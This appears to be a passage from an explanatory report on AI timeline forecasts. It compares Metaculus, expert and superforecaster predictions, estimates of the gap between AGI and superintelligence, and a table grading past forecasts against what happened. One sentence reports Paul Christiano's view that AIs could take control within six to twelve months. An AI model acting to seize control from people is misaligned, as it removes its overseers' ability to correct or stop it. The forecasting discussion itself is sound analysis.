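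Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, estimates a somewhat less than 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if none had arrived by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting and others should have changed their minds months ago. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences, thinks AIs could take control within six to twelve months.

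### Metaculus and the movement of forecasts

Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit and revise at any time. Its February median of 2033 is about 25 years earlier than the expert panel's implied date. Definitions explain little of the difference. Metaculus's definition is stricter than the panel's in one respect, because it requires the AI to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may simply be more optimistic about it than invited economists and policy researchers.

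Metaculus forecasts have also moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasts from Metaculus and more than a dozen named forecasters who use similar definitions. From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasts moved to earlier dates. During 2025, those from Metaculus, Kokotajlo and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all moved to later dates. Between January and April 2026, every forecast that changed moved to an earlier date.

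FutureSearch notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If you expect next year's news to make your date three years earlier, you already have a reason to move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters have been too slow to learn, while reversals like those of 2025 suggest that they are reacting to the latest models. The record contains both patterns, so some of November's changes may be overdue, and others may be reversed if the models released in the spring are unimpressive.

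### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. Most recent forecasts give a shorter gap, but its length depends on what the machine must be able to do. Alexander's middle estimate is four years for genius-level AI. For AI that could produce a century of technology in a year, *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, a 50% chance that it is under ten and a 75% chance that it is under fifty.

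One argument for a short gap is that AI could help improve AI. Alexander also points to chess and Go, where programs went from beating some professionals to beating every human in only a few years. In many other fields, AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and the distance from expert to genius looks smaller.

Games may be a misleading guide because they suit self-play unusually well. In fields without a clear winner, most training examples come from human work, and none of them show work better than the best humans can do. An AI could also beat experts by being extremely good at some things while still being foolish at others. Alexander gives the example of a system that gets distracted and forgets the problem. Fixing enough of those weaknesses to match a genius in every area could take years. Chip shortages might also start to slow progress only after AGI had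 arrived.

Fitting a century of technological progress into one year would also require time for people to tinker with each generation of technology. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, a hundred of them cannot fit into one year, however much thinking is done. Alexander replies that the pace of technology has already changed enormously, and that people now discover more in a year than they did in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC.

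Adding his two middle estimates, 2034 for AGI and ten years for the gap, gives 2044. That sum is the true median only if an early AGI always comes with a short gap. The opposite extreme is to assume that the two are unrelated. In the table below, each row represents a quarter of Alexander's probability for AGI, each column represents a quarter of his probability for the gap, and the dates and gaps are rough midpoints:

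| AGI arrives in | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 5 years | Gap of 25 years | Gap of 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2032 | 2052 | 2102 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2035 | 2055 | 2105 |
| 2039 | 2040 | 2044 | 2064 | 2114 |
| 2065 | 2066 | 2070 | 2090 | 2140 |

Eight of the sixteen combinations give 2055 or earlier, and the other eight give 2064 or later, so the median is around 2060. The truth probably lies between the two answers, because powerful self-improvement would both bring AGI forward and shorten the gap, while some obstacles, such as the slow spread of technology, affect only the gap. Alexander's most likely scenario is earlier than either, with AGI in 2031 and this kind of superintelligence in the late 2030s. All three dates fit his beliefs, because a few very long delays make the median later without changing which scenario is most likely.

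The AI Futures Project expects the last steps to superintelligence to take months. It forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything by the end of that year. In one calculation it cites, a simple model by Tom Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year if AI can keep improving its own software without more chips.

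Part of the disagreement with Alexander is over whether superintelligence means outthinking every expert or producing a century of new technology, which would also require factories. The rest depends on whether AI research would run short of computing power once it had more than enough researchers. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his own understanding, and says self-improvement could fizzle out or "go vertical".

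### Who has been too early, and who too late?

Todd, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2025 case for AGI by 2030, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

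High-profile predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of the five predictions it could settle by September had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Because the ledger selects the highest-profile public claims, its failure rate doesn't apply to forecasters in general.

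The examples below come from these two collections and the Institute's panel, apart from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers: a famous open mathematics problem solved by about 2054 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Experts: a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
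| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion of yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | They still have jobs |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |

The forecasts that were too slow were mostly about AI's test results and revenue, while those that were too fast were mostly about AI replacing people. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. The same forecaster could therefore have greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and greatly overestimated its effect on jobs.

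Todd traces some of his errors to extending test scores along a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He also assumed that the faster pace since 2024 might partly fade, but it didn't. In mathematics, he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and finding something new, and gave a breakthrough of this kind only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted one in July 2025, and Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

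Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Accurate predictions of benchmark scores a year ahead are some evidence for their general view of the field, but much weaker evidence for the 2030 date, which also depends on whether AI that scores well can also do whole jobs.

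The AI 2027 scenario has a similarly mixed record. Its makers estimated in August that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But a critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the speed-up of AI research, the part that matters most to the story, was only 17% of the predicted level. The critic said the overall score mostly reflected less relevant measures, such as benchmarks and data centre construction. One of the scenario's defenders replied that revenue is hard evidence of usefulness and had since exceeded the prediction.

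METR's report then reversed the comparison, putting the research speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Research can hardly have sped up that much in one autumn, so most of the change probably came from better information about what was happening inside Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's record on its most important number therefore still depends on an estimate based on evidence that outsiders can't inspect.

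Superforecasters' poor results have some bearing on Hanson's method, because they also tend to start from how often similar things have happened before. Over these 18 months, that approach did worse than following technical trends. Superforecasters seem to have adjusted. In the spring of 2026, their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

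The panel's members have mostly expected AI progress to be slower than it was, which may be a reason to move their date for AGI earlier. How far to move it depends on whether the AGI question is more like FrontierMath or the forecast about radiologists. The panel's definition requires a system to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, including work where nobody has written down the right answer. Radiology is one of the few such occupations for which a forecast's date has already passed.
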